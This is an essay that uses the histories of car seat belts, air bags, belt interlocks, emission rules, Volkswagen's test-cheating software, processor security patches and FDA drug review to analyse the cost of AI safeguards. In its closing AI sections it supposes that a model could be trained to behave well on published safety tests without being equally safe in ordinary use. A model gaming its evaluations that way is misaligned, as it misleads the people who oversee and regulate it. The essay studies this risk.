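American carmakers long believed that "safety doesn't sell", meaning that their customers would not accept even a small cost for it. Cars are a good test of this belief because their safety features mostly protect the people who pay for them. If buyers won't pay for safety in a car, they are unlikely to pay for it where it protects strangers.

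### Ford tries to sell safety

In 1949 Nash Motors installed seat belts in 40,000 cars. A year later, the company found that customers had used only 1,000 of them. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, points out that nobody had yet made a serious effort to explain belts to the public. Many people thought they were better off being thrown from a crashing car than staying in it, or feared that a belt would trap them in a fire or under water. Researchers at Cornell University found that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Only about one injury accident in 500 involved a fire.

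Ford tried selling safety to better-informed customers. Its 1956 models had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way on impact and a mirror with a plastic backing, which made the glass less likely to fly out if it broke. Buyers could also order seat belts, at about $30 installed for a front-seat pair, and padding for the dashboard and sun visors. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety, which no carmaker had made a major selling point before.

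The new options did well compared with other features in their first year on Ford cars:

| Option | First year | Share of buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety padding** | 1956 | 45% |
| **Automatic transmission** | 1951 | 25% |
| **Seat belts** | 1956 | 14% |
| **Tinted glass** | 1952 | 6% |
| **Power steering** | 1953 | 4% |

Ford claimed that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts. By another count in the study, customers ordered them with 11.2% of the cars. Both numbers may understate demand, because Ford ran short. Its suppliers were used to selling about 50 buckles a month to the aircraft industry, and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day.

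General Motors' (GM) Chevrolet nevertheless took the sales lead at the end of 1955. In late January 1956, Ford's management told its publicists to play down safety and promote styling and performance. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. The industry concluded that the campaign had failed and for years cited it, along with the Nash belts, as proof that customers did not want safety.

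Ronan rejects that reading. Car sales fell across the industry in 1956, but Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Ford had also expected a bad year, because it had hardly changed its styling while Chevrolet had a new look. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars. GM executives reportedly pressed Ford to end the campaign because they thought talk of crashes would put people off driving and hurt every carmaker.

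The figures do not prove that the campaign helped, though. Ford's share was about 27% in February, when the safety advertising was ending, and about 28.5% by the end of the model year. In 1957, with conventional advertising and no new safety features, its share reached 30.4%. Someone who believed safety hurt sales could cite those numbers too. Styling, prices and the usual seasonal pattern could explain any of these changes, and there is no comparison with the same car sold in the same year without the campaign. The estimate of 200,000 extra sales depends on the accuracy of Ford's forecast.

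The study's sales figures also conflict. It reports that factory sales fell by 25.5% at Ford and 26.6% across the industry, but its own totals show an industry decline of only about 15%, which would mean Ford lost market share. Registrations are probably the better guide because they count cars that reached customers, but a gain of less than one percentage point is too small to settle the argument.

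The orders for belts are better evidence. About one buyer in seven would pay for safety, which is a sizeable minority, but the rest would not, at least at that price and in that year. A firm can make money from a minority by selling a safety feature as an option. If it builds the feature into every product, the other buyers also have to find it tolerable.

Competition did push a reluctant GM to act. In 1955 a committee of car engineers, chaired by GM's safety engineer, had concluded that recommending belts would be unethical until more was known about their effects in major collisions. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the industry never published it. By the end of that autumn GM was offering belts as an option. But buyers could not easily tell a good belt from a bad one. Consumers Union tested 39 brands in early 1956, and 26 failed, including belts sold as options for Chevrolets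 and Packards.

Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. That death toll is almost certainly too high, because it relies on Ford's estimate that belts would save 20,000 lives a year, which assumed that everybody had one and wore it. In the early 1970s, when every new car had belts, the Transportation Research Board put their use at 12% to 15%. At 15%, the same calculation gives 30,000 deaths.

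Fitting belts did not make people wear them in Britain either. Carmakers there had to fit front belts from 1965, in the hope that drivers would get into the habit of wearing them. Wearing a belt takes a little effort on every trip, even after the buyer has paid for it. Only about 30% of drivers wore belts by the early 1970s, despite intensive advertising, according to *Paternalism in Historical Context*, a history of British helmet and seat belt laws.

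### What people would pay for an air bag

Air bags require no such effort, so their sales are a cleaner test of whether people will pay for protection. In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, Mannering and Winston (1995) found that carmakers offered air bags because customers would pay for them, and that customers became willing to pay more as they heard about real crashes from friends and the news. They concluded that the market had generally worked well, and that this cast doubt on the value of regulating car safety.

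That challenged earlier work by Arnould and Grabowski (1981), who in *Auto Safety Regulation* had treated low seat belt use as a possible market failure, caused by poor information and by costs that fall on other people. Each view may be right for the product it covers, since someone who never bothers to buckle up could still gladly pay for a device that works automatically.

But buyers vary a lot around the average in how much they are willing to pay. In *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015) tried to estimate from used-car prices how much different buyers valued an air bag. The details here come from their 2012 working paper of the same name.

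Rohlfs and colleagues estimated how much air bags added to a car's price by comparing versions of the same model made just before and just after the manufacturer added the air bag. They adjusted for the difference in age, so most of the remaining difference in price should be due to the air bag. Comparing different models with and without air bags would give the wrong answer, because expensive cars got air bags first and had other attractive features too.

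Next they estimated a demand curve by tracking the price premium for air bags as these went from rare to common. Suppose only a quarter of the cars on sale in a given year have one. The quarter of buyers who want it most will get it, and competition among them will push the premium up to what the least keen of them would pay. That buyer is at the 75th percentile, meaning that three-quarters of buyers value the air bag less. When half the cars have one a few years later, the premium shows what the middle buyer would pay, and when three-quarters have one, it shows what a buyer at the 25th percentile would pay.

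The premium for a driver's air bag in 1991 was between $2,000 and $8,000 in 2010 dollars, depending on the price data and the statistical controls. It fell by several hundred dollars a year. The estimates for different buyers were:

| Buyer | Value placed on a driver's air bag |
|---|---|
| **75th percentile** | $1,881 to $8,117 |
| **Median** | $1,126 to $3,952 |
| **25th percentile** | −$1,146 to $386 |

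A negative value means that the buyer would have paid to avoid the air bag. If the estimates are right, a sizeable share of buyers saw a life-saving device as a defect. But the negative estimates are imprecise, and most of the values of life calculated from them were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Economists convert such prices into the value of a statistical life, which is the price people pay for a small reduction in risk divided by the size of the reduction:

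value of a statistical life = price premium ÷ reduction in the chance of death

Suppose an air bag costs $2,000 and reduces the chance of dying by 200 in a million over the remaining life of the car. A million buyers would pay $2 billion and prevent 200 deaths, or $10 million for each life saved. By this measure, the estimates of what the median buyer would pay ranged from about $6.6 million to $13 million per life saved. That was more than several recent studies had found, so the typical buyer did value safety.

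Buyers were much worse at judging how much safety they were getting. Driver's air bags prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles and passenger air bags only about 4, but people paid similar amounts for both. Rohlfs and colleagues suggest that buyers went by gut feeling, or wanted to protect their families equally. Either way, the price depended more on whether an air bag was there than on how well it worked. A firm selling to such buyers has more reason to add a recognisable safety feature than to make it work well.

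The two studies are in some tension, because the demand curve is accurate only if people's opinion of air bags stayed roughly the same while supply grew, and Mannering and Winston found that willingness to pay was rising. Rohlfs and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of consumers willing to pay $500 extra for an air bag also rose, from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992, but they argue that opinion was steadier by the late 1990s, when much of their data begins. In 1997, however, 26% of people said their view had become less favourable over the previous three years, while 19% said it had become more favourable. Part of the fall in price may therefore reflect lost trust.

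People had some reason to lose trust. The Mercatus Center's *Advanced Air Bags* (1998), a submission opposing the federal air bag rules, reports that air bags had killed 105 people by June 1998, 61 of them children. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that they had saved about 3,148 people, or 30 for every person killed. That overall benefit would have done little to reassure short drivers, who have to sit close to the steering wheel. NHTSA's own crash test had contributed to the problem by requiring air bags to protect an average-sized man without a seat belt. A bag strong enough to do that could kill a smaller person close to it.

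Air bags are also hard to credit to the market alone. From 1984, federal rules required carmakers to phase in automatic protection, either air bags or belts that moved into place by themselves. Chrysler promised in 1988 to put air bags in all its cars by 1990, and said that regulation was the main reason. Ford and GM moved more slowly, saying that customers would not pay. But customers preferred air bags to the awkward automatic belts, and carmakers were already switching when Congress made air bags compulsory in 1991, with deadlines later in the decade. Regulation forced carmakers to provide automatic protection, but buyers strongly influenced which kind they provided. Winston and colleagues suspected that drivers then offset the added safety by driving faster, but even if they did, they had still been willing to pay for it.

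### The car that would not start

The seat belt interlock, by contrast, lasted about a year. NHTSA had begun in 1972 with a milder measure, a light and buzzer that came on if a front-seat occupant was not wearing a belt. Drivers learned to silence it by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it. The interlock, compulsory from August 1973, prevented this by letting the engine start only if the driver first sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt.

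NHTSA had paid for one trial beforehand. Cohen and Brown (1973), in *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems*, fitted rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with four systems in turn. Counters in the boot recorded how often people started the engine and how often they pulled out the belt.

| System | Trips with belt use | Drivers interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 23% | 152 |
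| **Light and buzzer** | 51% | 300 |
| **Light and buzzer that checked the order of events** | 49% | 287 |
| **The same, with interlock** | 56% | 94 |

All three warning systems more than doubled belt use, but the differences among them could have been due to chance. The regulator therefore had little evidence that preventing the car from starting increased belt use more than annoying the driver did. The newer systems had a shoulder belt that drivers could not detach, and far more people said they had worn it. Cohen and Brown considered these systems distinctly safer for that reason.

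Nearly a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Another 19% of those with the interlock said they would modify it. These answers were the most useful result in the trial, because people have little reason to tamper with a car they will return in a few days. The sample was also narrow, since more than 95% of the drivers were men and most were on business trips.

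At first, the interlock seemed to increase belt use greatly. In a 1975 study described by the Transportation Research Board, observers watched drivers at 138 sites in and around six American cities. They found that 59% of drivers wore a belt in 1974 models, which had the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. A survey of 19 cities initially found 67% against 28%.

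Belt use then fell, according to the month-by-month survey results in *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975). In February 1974, 64% of drivers and front-seat passengers in 1974 cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, but by November only 41% did. In 1973 cars the share stayed between 3% and 6% throughout, so the fall was not part of a general trend.

Telephone interviews with more than 2,000 owners and drivers suggest why. A third said somebody had disabled the interlock on their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% got around it at least some of the time, for instance by starting the engine without sitting down. The combined 46% is close to the share of rental drivers, roughly half, who had said they would disconnect or modify it.

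Some of these people disliked belts, and only 31% called the shoulder belt comfortable. But even among drivers who usually wore both belts, 41% had an unfavourable opinion of the interlock. About one driver in five reported a malfunction, and the most common complaint was that the car would not start even with the belt fastened. Half of those with a fault had not had it repaired.

In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or buzzers lasting more than eight seconds. In the last two months of that year, 51% of front-seat occupants in interlock cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which predated the interlock. A light and chime lasting four to eight seconds replaced the interlock. In a later rental-car trial, 13.1% of drivers with that reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

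Some drivers who had gone along with the interlock later stopped wearing their belts. A later survey in Automotive Fleet found that 29.2% of people driving 1974 cars wore belts, only modestly above the 21.1% for 1976 models. A measure that many owners bypass can still do some good, but a survey taken while the cars are new will overstate the benefit.

### Why air bags and belt laws lasted

An air bag mostly adds to the cost of a car, and few owners gain anything by disconnecting it. The exceptions were people for whom air bags posed a particular risk, and from late 1997 NHTSA let them apply for permission to fit an on-off switch. The interlock, by contrast, took away a function that drivers wanted several times a day.

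The survival of belt laws is harder to explain, because they too tell drivers what to do. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by about two to one over policies that used interlocks or fines to make people change their behaviour. British politicians tried at least ten times between 1973 and 1981 to pass a belt law, and failing to wear a belt became an offence there only in 1983. A policy's unpopularity before it takes effect is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last.

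Belt laws and the interlock also differ in whom enforcement burdens. A belt law doesn't inconvenience people who already wear belts, and a driver who ignores it may be fined but can still start the car. A faulty interlock sensor could strand a driver who had buckled up. Police officers can also use their judgment when enforcing a belt law, whereas the interlock worked automatically.

Carmakers also put money and organisation behind the belt laws, which they could support because their customers would bear the burden. In 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, offered to drop the rule on automatic protection if states covering two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt laws by 1989. Carmakers started a lobbying group to persuade the states. The states did not meet the condition, so carmakers had to provide automatic protection anyway, but by 1992 state belt laws covered 93%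 of Americans.

Enforcement also mattered. By 2002 belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69% in the others. States with stricter laws may have had more careful drivers to begin with, so it is better to compare the same state before and after its law changed. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a review of safety technology and laws, cites a 2004 study that found a 14% rise in belt use in states that moved to stricter laws. National use rose from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in 2002 and 85% in 2010.

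Timing and equipment may also help explain why belt laws succeeded and the interlock failed. By the time most states passed belt laws, belts were more comfortable and the case for them was better known. The interlock arrived in a whole model year of cars at once, when few drivers wore belts and the sensors were unreliable. With better equipment and a slower introduction, it might have lasted longer.

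### Ratings, reminders and newer devices

Carmakers have since developed reminders that are harder to ignore than an eight-second chime and easier to tolerate than an interlock. Ford's BeltMinder sounds a chime and flashes a light on and off for up to five minutes. Early research found that it increased drivers' belt use by 7%. In NHTSA interviews for the Transportation Research Board, nearly two-thirds of people who wore belts only some of the time considered the new reminders acceptable, and about 80% expected them to be effective. These people had tried the devices only briefly, so their answers may have the same weakness as the rental drivers' answers.

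Crash-test ratings gave carmakers a further reason to install reminders when Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, began giving higher scores to cars with good ones. Ratings let buyers compare cars on safety features they cannot judge in a showroom, such as steering columns and warning chimes, and they give carmakers that spend money on safety something to advertise. But firms design for the test, as they did with American air bags, so the ratings are only as good as the tests behind them.

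Interlocks still attract interest as an option for people who don't respond to reminders. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of a device that keeps a car out of gear until its occupants buckle up. The institute concluded that the device could be effective. The 32 volunteers had recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt, which made them the right group for measuring the benefit, but a much broader trial would be needed to find out how everyone else would react.

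American law has moved back towards stronger warnings. In 2012 Congress lifted the eight-second limit on buzzers but kept the ban on requiring belt interlocks. NHTSA adopted a rule in January 2025 that strengthens the front-seat warning and adds one for the rear seats. As adopted, the rule was to take effect for front seats in September 2026 and for rear seats a year later.

A 2021 law goes further and directs NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for the rule. Like the 1974 interlock, such a device could keep a car from being driven, but it would also protect people outside the car, which strengthens the case for requiring it.

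The main difficulty with a device that stops drunk drivers is that even a very accurate one could stop more sober drivers than drunk ones. Suppose one trip in 1,000 has a drunk driver, and the device stops 95% of those trips and wrongly stops only 0.1% of the others. In a million trips, it would stop 950 drunk drivers and 999 sober ones. The 1974 interlock had far more faults than this hypothetical device.

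### How far a driver resembles an AI user

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that refuses requests. If very few users want help with a crime, even an accurate filter can refuse more honest people than criminals. An honest user who is wrongly refused is like the driver who has fastened the belt and still cannot start the car. That experience badly damaged the interlock's reputation, so developers should probably worry more about false refusals than their average rate alone would justify.

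Other AI safety measures are more like air bags. A second model that checks medical advice for errors in the background protects users without requiring any effort from them, and adds a little to the price. The history of air bags suggests that many people would pay for such a checker, particularly after hearing of cases where one helped. It also suggests that they would have trouble telling good checkers from poor ones unless someone tested and rated them.

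Drivers and AI users have different ways of escaping a safety measure they dislike. Owners of 1974 cars could disconnect the interlock by pulling out a plug, but they could not buy a new car without one. Someone who uses an AI model through the developer's own service cannot disconnect its safeguards, but can change supplier in minutes. Users of an open-weight model can disconnect the safeguards or change supplier. Everyone can also apply political pressure, which eventually ended the interlock requirement.

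The comparison with cars is weakest for AI safeguards against misuse, which mostly protect people other than the customer. Drivers who refused seat belts were mainly risking their own lives, yet most of Ford's customers did not order them. Willingness to pay for safeguards against misuse should therefore be lower than any recorded for seat belts or air bags. Exhaust controls are a closer match because drivers had to accept less power and use more fuel to clean air that everybody breathes.

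## Does the performance cost shrink over time? Emission controls and processor patches

A driver who buys a cleaner car pays the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit. Suppose an exhaust device costs $200 and prevents $500 worth of illness, spread over a city of a million people. The buyer's share of that benefit is a twentieth of a cent. If all million people fitted the device, each would pay $200 and get $500 worth of benefit, but a driver who fitted one alone would lose almost the full $200.

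Carmakers made much the same point to their customers. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reproduces a 1973 Chrysler advertisement warning that the coming US standards could add $1,300 to the cost of owning and driving a car. The advertisement said buyers would get "very little more" in return than they already had. That was a fair enough description of the buyer's own benefit, but it left out the benefit of cleaner air to everyone else.

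It is hard to test how much buyers would have paid for cleaner cars, because they have rarely had the choice. An article in Access Magazine on the same research points out that American rules let light trucks pollute more than cars for over thirty years, yet nobody marketed cars as cleaner than trucks. A tax on each car's pollution would have given drivers a reason to care, but Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues consider such a tax technologically infeasible. Most countries instead limit what new cars may emit per mile.

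### Cars that ran badly, then better

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set car emission limits that no existing technology could meet and let firms choose how to comply, as Equitable Growth (2016) describes. An uncontrolled car emitted about 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 90 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The Act allowed 0.41 and 3.4 grams starting with the 1975 model year.

Carmakers had met earlier, looser limits by adjusting the engines they already made. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, describes how they delayed the spark, mixed more air with the fuel and pumped extra air into the engine. As the limits tightened, these methods increasingly hurt performance and fuel economy. The industry called the lost quality "drivability", which includes how smoothly a car starts, idles and picks up speed.

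*The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards* (Bresnahan and Yao, 1985) puts a money value on the loss of drivability under the standards of 1972 to 1981. For the first standards of the 1970s, this loss was larger than the cost of the equipment and of the extra fuel. An official who counts only equipment and fuel can therefore miss much of the cost. For example, if the equipment costs $100, the extra fuel costs $150 and buyers would pay $300 to have the old drivability back, the official counts only $250 of a $550 total.

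Bresnahan and Yao also found that better technology later allowed car quality to rise again, so the newer standards cost much less than people had believed. The first big improvement was the catalytic converter, which most new American cars had from 1975. It cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so engineers had less need to detune the engine. Chen and colleagues cite Bresnahan and Yao's estimate that the converter saved consumers a net $310 per car, in 2002 dollars, compared with another estimate of $65.

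Factory records fit this account fairly well. Berry, Kortum and Pakes (1996), in *Environmental Change and Hedonic Cost Functions for Automobiles*, used confidential census data from about 20 assembly plants a year to estimate the cost of materials per car, adjusting for weight, power, fuel economy and air conditioning. Emission limits tightened sharply in 1975 and again in 1980. Adjusted costs did not rise noticeably in 1975, but they rose from about 12% above their 1972 level in 1979 to about 25% above it in 1980. One explanation they offer is that the early fixes were crude and cheap but made cars perform worse, while later ones were more expensive and reduced performance less.

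The lack of a jump in 1975 is weak evidence, though. Each year's estimate has a margin of error of about 4%, or $250 a car, and official price statistics put the added cost of emission equipment that year at $176. The study could easily have missed an increase that small. The later jump is clearer, since the same statistics show $632 of added cost between 1979 and 1982. The estimated upward trend also disappears once Berry and colleagues account for which technology each car used.

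Much of that money went to the three-way converter, which removes nitrogen oxides (NOx) as well as the other two pollutants. It works only if the engine burns air and fuel in a ratio very close to 14.5 to 1, so the car needs an oxygen sensor and precise fuel control. Both also make a car run better, and the converter made unnecessary other devices that had hindered the engine.

General Motors' head of environmental affairs called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975, but Volvo was selling cars with it in California by late 1976. According to Dexter, rising wages and a strong currency were hurting Swedish carmakers' American sales, and Volvo and Saab responded with better technology. He thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown that the device was practical, and the government would have weakened the standards. Every carmaker had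 to meet the standards, and competition then favoured the firm that could do so with the least loss of performance.

Delay helped too. The government postponed the 1975 limits until 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and set looser interim limits. It also relaxed the final NOx limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, and about a third of gasoline cars in 1981 and 1982 had waivers for carbon monoxide. But firms may stall to get more of this flexibility. Regulators suspected Chrysler of stalling, because it was spending only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford.

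Firms can also move faster than they admit. In March 1964 carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them from outside suppliers, which triggered a requirement to install controls. By August the carmakers had found that they could fit their own devices for the 1966 model year.

### How much of the cost went away

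Costs usually fall as a manufacturer gains experience. One government projection, quoted by Chen and colleagues, put the investment cost of emission controls per car, in 1970 dollars, at

C = 350 − 110 × (1 − e^(−0.33t))

where t is the number of years after 1976. The cost starts at $350 and approaches $240, with half of the fall in the first two years or so. Experience alone would thus remove less than a third of the cost. The recovery in drivability depended more on replacing the technology than on making the old kind more cheaply.

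The actual cost of emission equipment peaked in 1981 at between $875 and $1,350 a car, in 2002 dollars, then fell gradually until 1994 while the standards stayed the same. New standards pushed it up again. Access Magazine describes the costs of regulation as "neither permanent nor cumulative", but estimates that emission controls added about $1,000 to the price of a car in the early 2000s, roughly as much as twenty years before. Cars were far cleaner by then, so the cost of removing a given amount of pollution had fallen a great deal even though the cost per car had not.

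Forecasts of a rule's cost are unreliable, particularly when they come from the firms that will have to comply. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared forecasts with actual costs and found that its own were within 20%, while carmakers' ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. But the EPA was evaluating its own forecasts, and independent comparisons are scarce.

There are also counterexamples. *Retrospective Assessment of the Costs of EPA's 1998 Locomotive Emission Standards* found that the initial cost per locomotive was higher than the EPA had predicted, though the total cost remains uncertain. Calpin and Plaza-Jennings (2012), in *A Look Back at EPA's Cost and Other Impact Projections*, report that the 2004 to 2010 rules for heavy trucks raised prices and maintenance needs and made trucks less reliable. They were writing for a truck dealers' association, which had an interest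 in that conclusion. Still, a haulier loses more when a truck breaks down than a commuter does when an engine hesitates.

Even so, Jacobsen and colleagues find that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since 1967, and that standards caused most of the fall. They do not think the standards were cost-effective, partly because limits on new cars give owners no reason to scrap old ones.

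### Volkswagen's way of avoiding the trade-off

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began work on a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter NOx limits were about to apply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, when they realised that they could not build one that met the limits and still attracted enough customers, they wrote software to cheat emissions tests.

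American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised that pattern and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to a Congressional Research Service report (Yacobucci, 2015). Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from the 2009 to the 2016 model years, and advertised them as "clean diesel".

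Customers therefore never learned that there was a trade-off, though some experienced part of it. Around 2012 some cars developed hardware faults, which the engineers blamed on the strain that the clean mode used during tests put on the exhaust system. The engineers improved the cheating software so that cars spent less time in that mode, and used the position of the steering wheel to help detect a test. Volkswagen told owners that the software update would improve their cars' durability and emissions.

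Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in March 2014 by measuring emissions on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Volkswagen misled regulators about the cause for another 18 months. The EPA sent the company a formal notice in September 2015, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies. Its $4.3 billion in penalties, added to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, brought the total in the United States alone to about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car. Legal disputes continue in Germany, where a court struck down Volkswagen's 2021 settlement with Audi's former chief executive, Rupert Stadler, in October 2026, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026).

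A penalty that large should deter a firm that expects to be caught. But if Volkswagen's managers had put the chance of being caught at 2%, the expected penalty would have been only $680 a car, which may be less than the cost of making the engine comply. The US settlement therefore required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it. Rules that apply to every firm keep honest firms from being at a disadvantage only if regulators can tell which firms are complying.

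### Processors that guess

Car buyers could not choose their emission controls, but computer owners can often switch a protection off. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of security flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in most of the world's modern processors. Both arise because processors save time by predicting what a program will need next and starting work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. By timing how long data takes to fetch, an attacker's program can detect these traces and use them to work out passwords and other secrets.

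Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory belonging to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The fix hides the kernel's memory while ordinary programs run, so the processor has to switch between two maps of memory whenever a program asks the kernel to do something, such as read a file. If each request takes an extra 0.2 microseconds, a program that makes 10,000 requests a second loses 0.2% of its time, and one that makes 500,000 loses 10%. Fixes for Spectre restrict the processor's guessing, which loses some of the speed it provided.

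Slowdowns accordingly varied with the type of work. Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, published these measurements in January 2018:

| Type of work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| **Databases handling many small transactions** | 8% to 19% |
| **Data analysis and Java programs** | 3% to 7% |
| **Scientific computing** | 2% to 5% |
| **Programs that mostly bypass the kernel** | Under 2% |

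Most people kept their system's default settings. Linux and desktop Windows had the main protections on by default, but administrators of Windows servers at first had to turn them on themselves. Developers also changed defaults that slowed systems too much. In late 2018, another Spectre protection slowed some tasks on Linux by up to half. After Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux's development, objected, the developers limited the protection to programs that needed it.

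In 2019 Linux gained a single setting that turns off nearly all of these protections. It appeals to people who run scientific computing clusters or play games on their own machines, and for some of them it is a sensible choice. The flaws matter most when a computer runs code from strangers, as a web browser or a shared cloud server does. A cluster that runs only its owner's programs gains little from the protections, which slow its calculations. Removing a car's catalytic converter also benefits the owner, but it exposes other people to more pollution.

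Later processors had some of the protection built in. *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) compared several generations and found that the slowdown on work that relies heavily on the operating system had fallen by as much as a factor of ten, to about 3%. Having the software fixes on by default probably encouraged this, because chips that no longer needed them looked faster in comparisons, which gave chipmakers a selling point.

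The reduction was uneven. In the same study, a test of JavaScript, the language that runs in web pages, was still about 20% slower on new processors, because the chips had no faster substitute for the fixes involved. Researchers also kept finding related flaws. The fixes for Retbleed, disclosed in 2022, slowed affected processors by 14% to 39% in its discoverers' tests. Intel's fix for Branch Privilege Injection, disclosed in 2025, slowed the chip that the researchers measured by at most 2.7%.

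Some protections have become redundant. In 2025 Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, decided to turn off Spectre protections in Intel's software for running calculations on graphics chips, for a performance gain of up to 20%. It reasoned that protections elsewhere in the system already covered the risk.

### What would make the alignment tax fall in the same way

In both industries, engineers first added the protection to existing designs, and much of the performance loss disappeared when they redesigned the product. They could remove that loss because it was a side effect of the protection, as an engine can have clean exhaust without hesitating. Some of the alignment tax is also a side effect, including the reasoning ability that crude safety training destroys and the computation that filters use, which Anthropic has already cut sharply. But when a developer stops a model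 from writing working attack software, removing that ability is the protection, so better engineering can reduce the loss only for honest users who can be told apart from attackers.

The safety tax would also fall faster if the required level of protection stayed the same. Emission equipment got cheaper between 1981 and 1994, when the standards did not change. AI developers are more like chipmakers, because attackers keep finding new methods and more capable models can do new kinds of harm. Developers' total spending on safeguards might stay level for years even as each safeguard gets cheaper, much as the cost of emission controls did.

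For the performance loss to shrink, someone also has to profit from reducing it. A developer whose safeguard reduces performance by 10% can recover the loss through research or by dropping the safeguard, and dropping it is cheaper. If a rule requires the developer and its rivals to keep the safeguard, research becomes the way to get ahead. A default setting is weaker than a rule, but it may be enough where most customers never change their settings. It would do less on an open-weight model.

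Any such rule needs a test that developers cannot prepare for too precisely. A company could train its model to behave well on published safety tests without making it equally safe in ordinary use, even if it didn't intend to cheat. Checking real use, as the road tests did, would help. But the road testers knew to measure grams of NOx per mile, which is much simpler than measuring whether an AI system reliably does what people intend.

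Finally, engineers need time to reduce the performance cost. Congress could postpone its emission limits for several years and accept dirtier air in the meantime, and engineers used those years to make compliance easier. A regulator that thought a single early failure of an AI system could be catastrophic would have much less room to wait. It would have to impose the safeguards while they still reduced performance a lot, or hold back the system until they reduced it less.

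## What happens when safety review delays or restricts a product? Medicines

Drug regulators routinely hold products back. An American company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so patients who would benefit have to wait. Congress made the FDA's review stricter in 1962 and faster in 1992, so the agency's record provides evidence on both kinds of mistake, approving a harmful product and delaying a good one.

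### The 1962 law and the missing drugs

From 1938, companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could start selling it after a fixed period unless the agency objected. In the late 1950s, reviews took about seven months on average.

Then doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, caused severe birth defects. An FDA reviewer had used her existing powers to keep it off the American market, but the scandal helped a stalled bill through Congress. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to show that a drug was effective for its intended use in controlled trials, which compare patients given the drug with patients given a dummy pill or an older treatment. Companies also had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug.

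Sam Peltzman, who later studied car safety rules, published the best-known criticism of the law in 1973. He counted the new drugs that reached the American market in an average year:

| | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New active ingredients** | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| **Other new drugs, such as new combinations** | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

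Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He valued the missing drugs by how much more than the price buyers would have been willing to pay. If a course of a new drug would have sold for $30 and a patient would have been willing to pay $50, the patient loses $20 when the drug never appears.

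Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account of this work, puts his estimate of the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year. He also calculated that weaker competition among drugs cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices. He found no sign that the law had reduced the share of new drugs that didn't work.

The number of new active ingredients fell by about 60% almost at once, so a gradual exhaustion of scientific ideas is unlikely to explain the drop. But the thalidomide scandal came at the same time as the law, and would probably have made companies, doctors and regulators more cautious anyway. British drug companies had the same science to draw on and faced the same scandal, but had no legal duty to prove efficacy for most of the 1960s. The number of new drugs relative to research spending fell in Britain too, though by less than in the United States. The law therefore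 probably explains only some of the American decline.

A more serious problem with Peltzman's valuation is that it relies on doctors being able to tell which drugs work. Congress had passed the law because it doubted that they could. If a patient pays $30 for a useless drug that the doctor believes in, the method counts a benefit where there was a $30 loss. The FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products that it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. It judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing some for decades. Many of the missing "other new drugs" in the table may therefore have been no loss.

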